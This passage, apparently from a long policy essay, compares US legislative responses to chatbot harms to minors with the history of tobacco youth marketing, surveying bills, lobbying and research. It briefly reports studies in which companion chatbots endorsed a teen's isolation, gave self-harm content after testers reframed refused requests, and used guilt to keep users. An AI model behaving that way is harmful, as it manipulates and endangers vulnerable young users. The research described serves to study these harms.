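Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing in March. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who drafted the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called the bills a "well-documented playbook" in which lobbyists supply the text and proxy groups imitate local support.

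Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google went through each bill provision by provision and was "consistent on what they want to see". He thought Hawaii's knowledge standard was too demanding because meeting it might require companies to verify ages or collect more data about their users.

There is good evidence that Google lobbied for these bills and tried to shape at least one of them, but the evidence that Google wrote them is weaker. Legislators often copy one another, so the resemblance to Oregon's law proves little. Five copies with the same new exemption are harder to explain by chance, but a trade group or another company could have supplied it. A narrow knowledge standard is also not unique to the bills Google supported, since SB 243's special duties apply only to users the operator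 "knows" are minors.

Groups on the other side also commonly draft bills. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model for legislators, treats chatbots as products and would hold their makers responsible for injuries. Writing a model bill is ordinary lobbying. The complaint against Google is stronger if its role was hidden, because a legislator who thinks she is copying Oregon may not notice additions.

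Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law that requires disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, bans gamified rewards for minors, and requires a protocol for pausing conversations about self-harm and directing users to help. These rules would make chatbots somewhat safer without exposing Google to many lawsuits. Cigarette companies' youth-prevention programmes similarly let them support a mild measure while resisting stronger ones. The comparison is limited because a school lesson did not bind the tobacco companies to anything, while even a weak chatbot law creates duties that an attorney general can enforce.

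Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho enacted their bills. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill. Nebraska's stalled in committee, but the state passed a different chatbot law.

### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress wrote at least four substantial bills on children and chatbots.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main terms for chatbots | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Age verification and no companions for minors | Senate Judiciary Committee, April 2026 |
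| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Family accounts that parents control | Senate committee, by August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Curtis (R), Schiff (D) | Child-safety, privacy and parental-control rules | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Guthrie (R) | Parental controls, and no posing as a licensed professional | Passed the House, June 2026 |

The GUARD Act is the closest of these to a cigarette age limit. It would ban AI companions that simulate relationships with minors and impose criminal penalties on companies that offer minors a chatbot that produces sexually explicit content (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). Accusers in California lack a rule that makes the sale itself illegal, and the act would supply one.

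Before the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on the GUARD Act, families who say chatbots harmed their children wrote to Senate leaders, urging them to pass strict safeguards (Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, 2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously, but in June it was still waiting for time on the Senate floor.

The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would leave more of the decision to parents. It would require companies to build "family accounts" through which parents can control how a child uses a chatbot, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive federal framework, also stresses parental control. No committee appears to have voted on it.

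The KIDS Act, which went furthest, is a package of a dozen or more online-safety bills, and chatbots are a small part of it. The rest covers topics such as private messaging for under-13s and age checks on pornographic sites, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The House passed it by 267–117 on 29 June 2026, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which it cleared by 11 votes.

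Republicans had pushed the package through committee in March on a party-line vote. To win over Democrats, its sponsor, Brett Guthrie, added privacy protections and agreed that states could keep stricter laws. But the House left out a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. The package instead calls for "reasonable policies" on listed dangers, including sexual exploitation and threats of violence. Senators Blackburn, Cantwell and Blumenthal opposed it because they wanted a duty of care (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026).

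On 5 August a Senate committee approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the social-media bill at the centre of the dispute (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). The committee advanced four child-safety proposals that day, some of them on chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The CHATBOT Act was probably among them.

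As of early December, none of the four chatbot bills appears to have become law. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will expire. Senators still hope to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill, but the measure already in the Senate's version concerns online sexual abuse and victims' right to sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

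Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill on 16 November that may matter more to chatbot cases. It would stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. The mother who testified as Jane Doe had described this problem. Mollenkamp reports that Myriam Gilles, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that letting families sue achieves nothing if their cases end up in secret arbitration.

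### Free speech and privacy

Civil-liberties groups object to the federal bills mainly because companies would have to find out which users are children before they could treat children differently.

The KIDS Act does not explicitly require age verification, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that it would lead to it, because companies afraid of liability would start asking for driving licences or scanning faces. Adults would have to prove their age too. Unlike a shop assistant who checks a licence before selling cigarettes, a website may keep a copy, which a chatbot company could link to a record of the user's most private conversations.

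This objection is hard to resolve. The obvious remedy is to limit a company's duties to users it actually knows are minors, but that weakens the law because the company can avoid those duties by not finding out users' ages. Extending the duties to every user who is probably a minor requires the company to examine all its users more closely. OpenAI's age prediction is a compromise because it spares correctly classified adults from proving their age, but it still works by analysing how people use ChatGPT.

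In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, the EFF also objects to Congress deciding how families should supervise AI (Mullin, 2026). A parental account depends on a helpful parent, which a teenager who wants to ask about violence at home may not have. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, the EFF accuses the House of trying to control Americans' browsing and private messages (McKinney, 2026).

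Free-speech lawyers also criticize the design rules. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said that the government may pursue people who use a website to cause harm, but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech." Courts have already blocked many state laws on children's online safety on First Amendment grounds.

Court rulings on chatbot laws are harder to predict because no appeals court has settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In the tobacco cases, which offer a rough guide, the Supreme Court struck down limits on what tobacco companies could say to adults but upheld rules on how shops displayed their products. By analogy, a two-hour limit or a crisis protocol for minors looks more likely to survive in court than a ban on chatbots that flatter people, because the ban regulates what a chatbot says. But a chatbot's product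 is words, so a judge could see even a time limit as a restriction on speech.

Critics also argue that the laws are poorly targeted. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology-policy think tank, argues that legislators have copied age verification and blanket bans from social media, where they did not work. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that differing state laws will be hard to comply with. The Chamber of Progress objects that the GUARD Act's definition of an AI chatbot would keep children from tutors and language-learning tools.

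A broad definition is a drafting problem, but legislators can fix it by naming the uses they mean to regulate. Parental controls, at least on their own, are a weaker alternative than Ambrose suggests because they depend on parents knowing that their child uses a chatbot. According to the figure Robbie Torney gave senators in 2025, most parents do not know this.

### From lawsuit to law

The American political response to the chatbot cases was much faster than the response to Joe Camel. The intervals below start from the earliest well-known lawsuit in each controversy.

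| Step | Joe Camel | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | December 1991 (Mangini) | October 2024 (Garcia) |
| Hearing in Congress | April 1994, after 28 months | September 2025, after 11 months |
| New state restrictions | November 1998, after almost 7 years | May 2025, after 7 months |
| Federal statute | June 2009, after 17½ years | None after 25 months |

Some of the entries are only roughly comparable. Congress had been passing laws on cigarettes since 1965, before the 1994 hearing at which R.J. Reynolds's chief executive denied surveying minors. The state restrictions of 1998 came from the Master Settlement Agreement, a contract rather than a law. New York's chatbot law of May 2025 requires a suicide protocol for companion chatbots but is not limited to children. California's law, which has specific protections for minors, came 12 months after Garcia sued. Tulfo and Liu call it the first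 of that kind, although New Hampshire's law on endangering children also dates from 2025 and took effect on the same day.

State legislatures also had more left to do about chatbots than about cigarettes. When Mangini sued, every state either already banned cigarette sales to minors or soon would, whereas the states started with no chatbot laws. A first law that requires a reminder every three hours is easier to pass than one that restricts an established industry's advertising.

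Even with those allowances, the difference in speed between the tobacco and chatbot responses is large in the states, but it is less clear in Congress. The House passed the KIDS Act nine months after the September 2025 hearing, but Congress has yet to send the president any of these chatbot bills. Even if it took another decade, it would still have acted faster than it did on Joe Camel. Juul is a tougher comparison because Congress raised the purchase age 15 months after the FDA's public warning. However, the FDA already had authority over Juul's product, and no federal agency has comparable authority over chatbots.

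## How the evidence against chatbots compares with the evidence against tobacco

State legislatures have moved faster on chatbots than they did on Joe Camel, with much less research to guide them. The evidence is strongest that minors use chatbots in very large numbers and that many chatbots, especially companions, have responded badly to teenagers in danger. The evidence that chatbots make minors in general lonelier or more suicidal is weak, and there is even less evidence that companies sought out children because children were profitable.

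The evidence against tobacco had a different gap. Critics could prove that cigarettes killed people and that R.J. Reynolds wanted teenage customers, but they struggled to prove that its Joe Camel cartoon made anyone start smoking.

| | Cigarettes | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the injury | More than 480,000 American deaths a year, mostly decades after the first cigarette | Unknown; families allege a small number of deaths, some of them of children |
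| Proof of cause | Settled for smoking and death, partial for advertising and starting to smoke | Detailed chat logs in single cases, weak and mixed evidence for minors as a group |
| Proof of targeting | Company memos about teenage smokers | Terms that admit 13-year-olds, but little about motive |
| Benefit to users | Very little | Real for learning, uncertain for companionship |
| Separating minors from adults | A shop can check ID, and a child loses nothing useful | Many services check nothing, and children have good reasons to use some of them |

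### From the advertisement to the death

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 similar hospital patients without it. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and his colleagues later followed more than 34,000 male British doctors for fifty years. Those who kept smoking died about ten years younger, on average, than those who had never smoked, and smoking killed about half of these smokers. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year.

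The youth-marketing charge also required evidence that advertisements led young people to smoke their first cigarette. The 1991 JAMA studies did not measure this effect, and later research only partly established it.

Because smoking is so deadly, even a small effect of advertising would matter. If the campaign turned a hypothetical 10,000 teenagers into lifelong smokers, about 5,000 of them would eventually die from smoking.

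With chatbots, the uncertain link is between the product and the injury. Everyone agrees that minors talk to chatbots, but the dispute is about how the conversations affect them.

### Surveys of use

Nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, and nearly three-quarters have used a chatbot by age 13, according to Common Sense Media (Chatterjee 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*). Almost one in five adolescents ask chatbots for mental health advice (Gotkine 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*).

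Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital conducted the largest international survey, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had human friends too. The survey is limited as evidence about children because its sample included adults.

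These surveys establish exposure, and one American survey also asked 3,466 adolescents about harm. According to the summary in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

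The numbers are alarming, but they depend on what a teenager counts as encouragement. A boy who asked for a bleak story and got one might tick the same box as a girl whom a chatbot urged to hurt herself. The survey also can't show what happened to either afterwards.

### Tests in which researchers pose as teenagers

Tests don't depend on memory because the researchers keep the transcript. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 widely used chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. A researcher posed as an adolescent in three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and a problem with drugs or alcohol. Two paediatricians scored the resulting 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

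Of the 30 assistant conversations, 25 were judged appropriate (83%), compared with only 10 of the 45 companion conversations (22%). The assistants referred the imaginary patient to a specific source of help in 22 of 30 conversations, and the companions did so in 5 of 45. The sample of companies is small, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Assistants can also give harmful answers. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers invented a 13-year-old who was harming herself. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time. When it refused, the researchers often got an answer by saying the question was for a presentation or a friend. In another study, which Nagata and colleagues cite, 90% of the companions and emotionally supportive chatbots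 endorsed a depressed teenager's plan to shut herself away and talk only to AI.

Newer general-purpose models do much better when a user states a suicidal intention outright. They still tend to miss hints scattered over many messages, which is how teenagers often talk. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, so nobody knows how closely the adult-written scripts resemble them. (The four researchers work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human counselling by text message, so they have a professional interest in the comparison.)

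What a chatbot replaces also matters. Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist, told a House panel in November 2025 that chatbots in one study responded appropriately to suicidal or delusional prompts 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human clinicians (Rev, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*). But few teenagers have a clinician they can ask in the middle of the night.

Even so, these tests are the strongest research behind the charge. Other researchers can repeat them, and a company that fails one knows what to fix.

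### Loneliness and dependence

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell which caused which. Several explanations would produce the same correlation. A lonely 16-year-old might open a companion app because she has nobody to talk to. A sociable one might gradually stop ringing her friends because the app is easier. Or a family might move to a new town, leaving their daughter lonely and with free evenings to spend on the app.

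There is some reason to expect lonely people to seek out companion chatbots. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

Following the same people over time helps establish which came first, the chatbot use or the distress. In a study of Chinese adolescents that Nagata and colleagues describe, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is the most relevant longitudinal result because it concerns minors, and it counts against the charge that chatbots harm children. But the study came out in 2024, before most of today's companion chatbots existed.

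Among adults, social chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other. According to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on a wellbeing app's website, a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults found that heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied Character.AI users, but only those aged 18 and over. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no direct link with well-being at the end. It had a tiny indirect link through continued use, with users who began one standard deviation above average in intensity scoring about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later.

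Even that small effect is uncertain, because 63% of the original participants dropped out. The researchers also think companions reduce well-being by taking time away from other people, but they measured time with other people only in the final survey. An unhappy user may have withdrawn from friends before turning to the app.

Tobacco companies also used to argue that correlation does not prove cause, and they were wrong about smoking. In the 1950s, the statistician R.A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a gene.

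By the same reasoning, chatbot companies have a better defence than cigarette makers had. When the difference between users and non-users is small, a trait such as shyness could explain it by being slightly more common among users.

Random assignment removes this problem, because chance decides who uses the product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports the results for the study's 183 participants. Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

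A larger trial did find an effect, though it tested AI assistants rather than companions. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to AI. Most of them (84%) used AI mainly for productivity, and some reported asking people for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot.

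If that result is right, a ban on companion chatbots would miss part of the problem. But the participants knew which group they were in, and those who had agreed to give something up may have made a special effort to be sociable.

Neither trial set out to study minors. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers assign a lonely 14-year-old to a romance with a chatbot. But with parents' consent, researchers could ask teenagers who already use companion chatbots to stop for two weeks.

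The evidence that teenagers become dependent on chatbots comes mainly from their own accounts. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes a study of forum posts about overreliance on Character.AI, and Nagata and colleagues describe young people who reported lost sleep, distress when they stopped and repeated relapses. These reports are credible as descriptions, but people who post about a habit are usually those who have trouble with it. Nicotine addiction, by contrast, has been studied for decades.

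Experts have made stronger claims than the studies support. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on children's screen time in January 2026, Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician, said that children learn who they are by attaching to other people and that AI companions "are exploiting this." Jean Twenge, a psychologist who studies teenagers and social media, admitted that there was less research on AI "because it is so new", but she was more worried about companion apps than about social media. These quotations come from *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release by Senator Maria Cantwell, who wants stronger regulation and presumably chose remarks that supported it.

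Radesky and Twenge were predicting harm, based on how children develop and on earlier technologies, rather than measuring it. Their reasoning is a sensible basis for caution, particularly with young children, whom almost none of the studies cover.

### What a few deaths can show

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviews 36 cases reported in the media in which people became delusional, dependent or suicidal after using chatbots. The worst outcomes occurred disproportionately among adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, but newspapers are also more likely to report a 14-year-old's suicide than a 40-year-old's.

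Cases like these cannot show how often chatbots lead to suicide, because some users of any popular product will die by suicide whether or not it harms them. A simple example shows the scale of the problem. Suppose that:

- an app has one million American users aged 13 to 17
- 6 in every 100,000 people of that age die by suicide each year, which is close to recent American rates
- the app's users are typical of their age group

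About 60 of the users would then die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect. Some of them would probably have told the app how they felt.

The expected number of deaths would be 66 if the app raised the risk by 10% and 54 if it lowered the risk by 10%. But the yearly total would usually vary between about 45 and 75 by chance alone, so researchers could not tell a harmful app from a helpful one by counting deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase, they would have to follow about 27 million users and as many similar non-users for a year, and there are only about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17.

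The third assumption is probably wrong as well. If the app attracted teenagers with twice the average risk, about 120 would die in a year, and anyone comparing them with the general population would wrongly attribute 60 of those deaths to the app.

By the same arithmetic, companies can't treat a low count as proof of safety. Families have publicly linked only a few children's deaths to Character.AI, fewer than would probably occur among its young users by chance. But many parents never see their child's chats, so nobody knows how many similar cases exist. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users over time to see whether chatbots affected their risk of suicide.

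A court deciding a family's case must instead determine whether a chatbot contributed to one child's death. The evidence for this can be better than it was for tobacco, because a chat log preserves every message, whereas a tumour carries no record of which advertisement led the patient to smoke. A chatbot could wrong a family even if the suicide rate stayed the same, for example by discouraging one teenager from telling his parents about suicidal thoughts while persuading another to tell hers.

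### Evidence of benefit

Smokers get some pleasure from cigarettes, but much of it is relief from the withdrawal that nicotine itself causes. Chatbots have more to offer. In one study of young adults that Nagata and colleagues cite, those who used AI for learning and exploration had lower levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness, while those who used it for emotional support had more depression and anxiety. The direction of cause is as uncertain here as it is for loneliness, so a company that dismisses correlations showing harm cannot rely on the learning result as evidence of benefit.

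There is also evidence, mostly from adults, that companions help. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher well-being, and the association was strongest among the loneliest. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 student users of Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts should be treated the same way as the accounts of harm. They suggest that companions may have saved some people, but they don't show how many, or whether a friend or a helpline would have done as well.

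The trials with the best results tested chatbots built for therapy. Wei told the House panel that one trained by clinicians reduced depression by about half over eight weeks, compared with a waiting list. In another trial, with women in a war zone, a chatbot reduced anxiety by 30% and human therapists reduced it by 50%. A character on a role-play app has had no such training, so its maker can't cite these results as evidence for its own product.

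Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that general-purpose chatbots could connect adolescents who already confide in them to proven mental health support. They object to chatbots that only refuse to talk or give a crisis number, a response that may protect the company more than the teenager. Their proposal is untested on a large scale, but tobacco has no equivalent, because no redesign of the cigarette would make smoking good for a 14-year-old.

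### Targeting and age

Reynolds's memos show why it wanted teenage smokers. Chatbot companies have been more open about accepting teenage users, but less is known about why they want them. Brewster and colleagues examined 25 chatbots and found that 10, including 4 of the 15 companion chatbots, accepted users from the age of 13. Meta's leaked rules show that its staff expected children to use its chatbots. Neither the age limits nor the leaked rules show that a company depended on children for its profits.

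There is better evidence that companions are designed to keep users of every age from leaving. Wei said that five out of six companions used guilt or other emotional pressure when a user tried to leave. This pressure could harm a child more than an adult, but it is not aimed at children in particular.

The idea of the replacement smoker does not apply well to chatbots either, because chatbot companies have not needed to recruit people as teenagers to have adult users. Chatbots have been popular only since late 2022, so most of their adult users must have started as adults. A company might still hope that a 14-year-old will keep using its chatbot for decades, but no document published so far shows a company planning its business around that hope.

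Age is also harder to check online than in a shop. Brewster and colleagues found that only 9 of the 25 chatbots had any procedure for verifying age, and they counted typing in a date of birth as one. Nine of the 15 companions claimed to be for adults only, but just 5 of the 15 had any such procedure.

Unlike keeping minors away from cigarettes, keeping them away from ChatGPT would deprive them of something useful, a tutor. The case for an age limit is therefore much stronger for companion chatbots, which did far worse in the tests and have fewer uses that a child would miss. For general-purpose chatbots, the evidence supports making them respond better to a child in trouble, which would also protect teenagers who lie about their age.

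## Why legislators act quickly when the victims are children

States passed chatbot laws before anyone knew how many children chatbots had harmed, so the strength of the evidence cannot explain why they acted so quickly. Political scientists, psychologists and sociologists have proposed other explanations. Most of these explain hearings, bills and state laws fairly well, but they explain federal statutes much less well, because those have usually come slowly even when the victims were children.

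### Sympathy without votes

Schneider and Ingram's *Social Construction of Target Populations* (1993) sorts the groups that laws affect by their political power and how favourably the public sees them.

| | Seen favourably | Seen unfavourably |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Advantaged: business, veterans, the elderly | Contenders: the rich, big unions |
| Weak | Dependents: children, mothers, disabled people | Deviants: criminals, drug addicts |

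Officials want to appear to support dependents, such as children. But children can't vote or fund campaigns, so an official gains little by spending money on them. Schneider and Ingram therefore expect symbolic measures, which let officials show great concern while spending little, and expect officials to leave much of the work to lower levels of government or the private sector.

The chatbot laws fit this pattern well. The most common rule in the state laws requires a chatbot to be identified as not human, which costs companies almost nothing. Congress has so far left the subject to the states. Schneider and Ingram also observe that officials can justify restrictions on children as protection from harm. An age limit is one such restriction, and the children it affects can't vote against it.

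In Lieberman, Ingram and Schneider's *Social Construction (Continued)*, Robert Lieberman calls social construction theory circular. If the only sign that officials favour children is that they pass laws to protect them, that favour can't also explain the laws. One way to avoid this problem is to compare how legislators respond to child and adult victims of the same product. Families have sued OpenAI over the deaths of adults as well as teenagers, making the same legal claims. Legislators have given adults some protection, such as crisis protocols, but they reserve session limits and break reminders for minors. Sympathy could explain the difference, but so could the reasonable belief that a 14-year-old judges risks less well than a 40-year-old.

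The theory also treats children as more uniform than they are. *Social Constructions of Children and Youth* (2020) applies all four of the theory's categories to young people. A 16-year-old who sells drugs gets much less sympathy than a 16-year-old who confides in ChatGPT. And children have parents who vote. California's new session limits are much more than symbolic, which is hard to explain if legislators consider only children's political weakness.

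### Stories that assign blame

A misfortune becomes a political problem when people believe that somebody could have prevented it. Deborah Stone, a political scientist, made this argument in 1989 in an article reprinted as *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022). A textbook chapter, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, summarizes the four kinds of story she distinguishes:

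- Accidental: nobody is at fault, as with a flood.
- Inadvertent: a well-meant policy has a harmful side effect.
- Mechanical: people cause harm through a machine, or through subordinates who carry out their will.
- Intentional: somebody knowingly caused the harm. The textbook's examples include cigarette makers that kept selling after they had evidence of the danger.

Accusers try to present a harm as intended, while the accused try to present it as an accident. Chatbot companies could at first plausibly claim accident, because nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. The leak of Meta's rulebook weakened that claim. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors, and two senators responded with a letter. Reuters reported similar behaviour in August, this time with evidence from the rulebook that Meta's staff had approved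 romantic conversations with minors. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and held a hearing within five weeks.

Other events also pushed the Senate to act, including the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI, filed 12 days after the leak. And a good causal story does not guarantee a law. Stone's title refers to policy agendas, and getting a problem onto the agenda is easier than winning 60 votes in the Senate. R.J. Reynolds's papers on teenage smokers became public in January 1998 and gave the company's accusers a strong story of intentional harm, but the McCain tobacco bill died in the Senate five months later.

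In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaigns, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink drew on Stone's work. They found that campaigns against bodily harm to vulnerable people were especially successful, above all when a short, clear chain of causes linked the harm to those responsible.

The youth-marketing charge against tobacco companies involved many steps over decades. A teenager sees a cartoon camel, tries a cigarette, becomes addicted and develops cancer forty years later. The Federal Trade Commission struggled to establish the first step, that seeing the cartoon led teenagers to try cigarettes. In the chatbot suits, the company's own product wrote the messages that the families blame, and the death came within months. This difference probably explains much of why the chatbot controversy moved faster than the tobacco one.

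Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco within 15 months of the FDA's warning, even though few people could point to a teenager whom Juul had killed. That makes Juul look like an exception, but an outbreak of lung injuries put more than 2,000 Americans in hospital in the second half of 2019. Although investigators traced most cases to illicit cannabis vapes, many people blamed vaping in general.

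### One named child

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save a six-year-old who needs an operation, but hardly react to a hospital budget cut that will cause a few more deaths among patients nobody can name. People give more to help a specific person than an unidentified one, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect.

The effect of identifying a victim is hard to test, because a name and a photograph also tell people something about the victim. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by revealing nothing about the recipients. Players in a laboratory game could share their money with others who had lost theirs. Players gave more if the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than if they were about to draw it. Donors to a house-building charity also gave more when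 they read that the charity "has selected" a family than when they read that it "will select" one.

For the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to complete an unrelated survey, then handed them a real appeal letter from Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, and others showed a photograph and short description of one girl. Half the participants first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

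| | Statistics | One girl |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| After the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The girl's story more than doubled donations. Teaching people about the inconsistency in their giving made them much less generous to her but hardly more generous to the unnamed children.

Later research makes the effect look much smaller. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. When Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed those experiments to allow for journals' preference for positive results, the average fell to 0.002. They also repeated the Save the Children study and found no effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. Another team asked 1,835 Americans to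 imagine donating toward a sick child's treatment, and giving the child's name and picture made no difference. Both teams asked about hypothetical donations, so they may have missed an effect on real ones, but the original result now looks unreliable.

Even a large effect on donors would be weak evidence of how legislators behave, because a donor is only deciding whether to give a few dollars of her own. Legislators restrict other people's businesses after months of lobbying, and they answer to voters for it.

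The University of Texas at El Paso's *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026) describes research by Krystia Reed, a psychologist there, in which bills named after victims won more public support than identical bills without a name or story. In an experiment with 1,000 American adults and an invented law on distracted driving, a victim's name also raised support overall, but only certain kinds of victim produced the increase. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) tested nearly 500 state legislators rather than voters and found that the focus of a story may influence their support under some conditions. However, the stories were about places without good food shops, which few people find as upsetting as a child's death.

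Named children probably influence legislators mainly because their parents can testify, give interviews and ask a senator how he voted, which these experiments don't test. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine did much of this for the chatbot bills. Nobody could do it for the teenagers Joe Camel might have recruited, because no one knew who they were and most would not fall ill for decades. Parents can also oppose a bill, as Cynthia Montoya did in Colorado when she thought the state's proposal was too weak.

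### The cost of voting no

If a legislator votes against something called the KIDS Act, an opponent can use that vote in a campaign advertisement. Recent votes suggest that many legislators worry about this. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in 2024, and the House passed the Take It Down Act 409–2 in April 2025. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and supporters promoted it with the stories of teenage victims.

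Voting against a child-safety bill is much safer politically when child-safety advocates oppose it too. In June 2026, 117 House members voted against the KIDS Act despite its title. New York's attorney general and 44 others had warned that the bill could weaken the states' power to protect children, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said this "weighed heavily" on her decision to vote no, according to Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell urged the House to reject what she called "bad legislation with a good title". Representative Yvette Clarke had said in March that an earlier version was "falsely labeled" as a child-safety measure, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

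Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who voted yes, called the bill a good first step, though he would have written it differently. Bill Foster of Illinois, who also voted yes, thought it was an improvement on earlier versions and told Politico that legislators often have to vote for imperfect bills. The members who voted yes did not say they were afraid to vote no, but politicians rarely admit to fear, so these explanations don't rule it out.

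Some legislators oppose these bills despite the political risk. Hours before the vote, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, called the package "dangerous" for privacy. He had already lost his bid for re-election, so he had little to lose by opposing a bill with that title, but that probably doesn't explain his opposition. He was also one of the two members who voted against the Take It Down Act, when he could still lose his seat.

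Some legislators avoid voting against a child-safety bill by making sure that no vote takes place. The House never passed the version of the Kids Online Safety Act that the Senate approved in 2024. It passed its own version, without a duty of care, only in 2026, as part of the KIDS Act. A committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, but the bill then waited for time on the Senate floor. Politicians can also support a rival bill. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243, so he could reject one chatbot bill for children and still take credit for another. Trade groups can be blunter because they don't face voters. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, called the KIDS Act unconstitutional on the day it passed the House.

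The cost of voting no therefore produces lopsided votes more reliably than it produces laws.

### Is it a moral panic?

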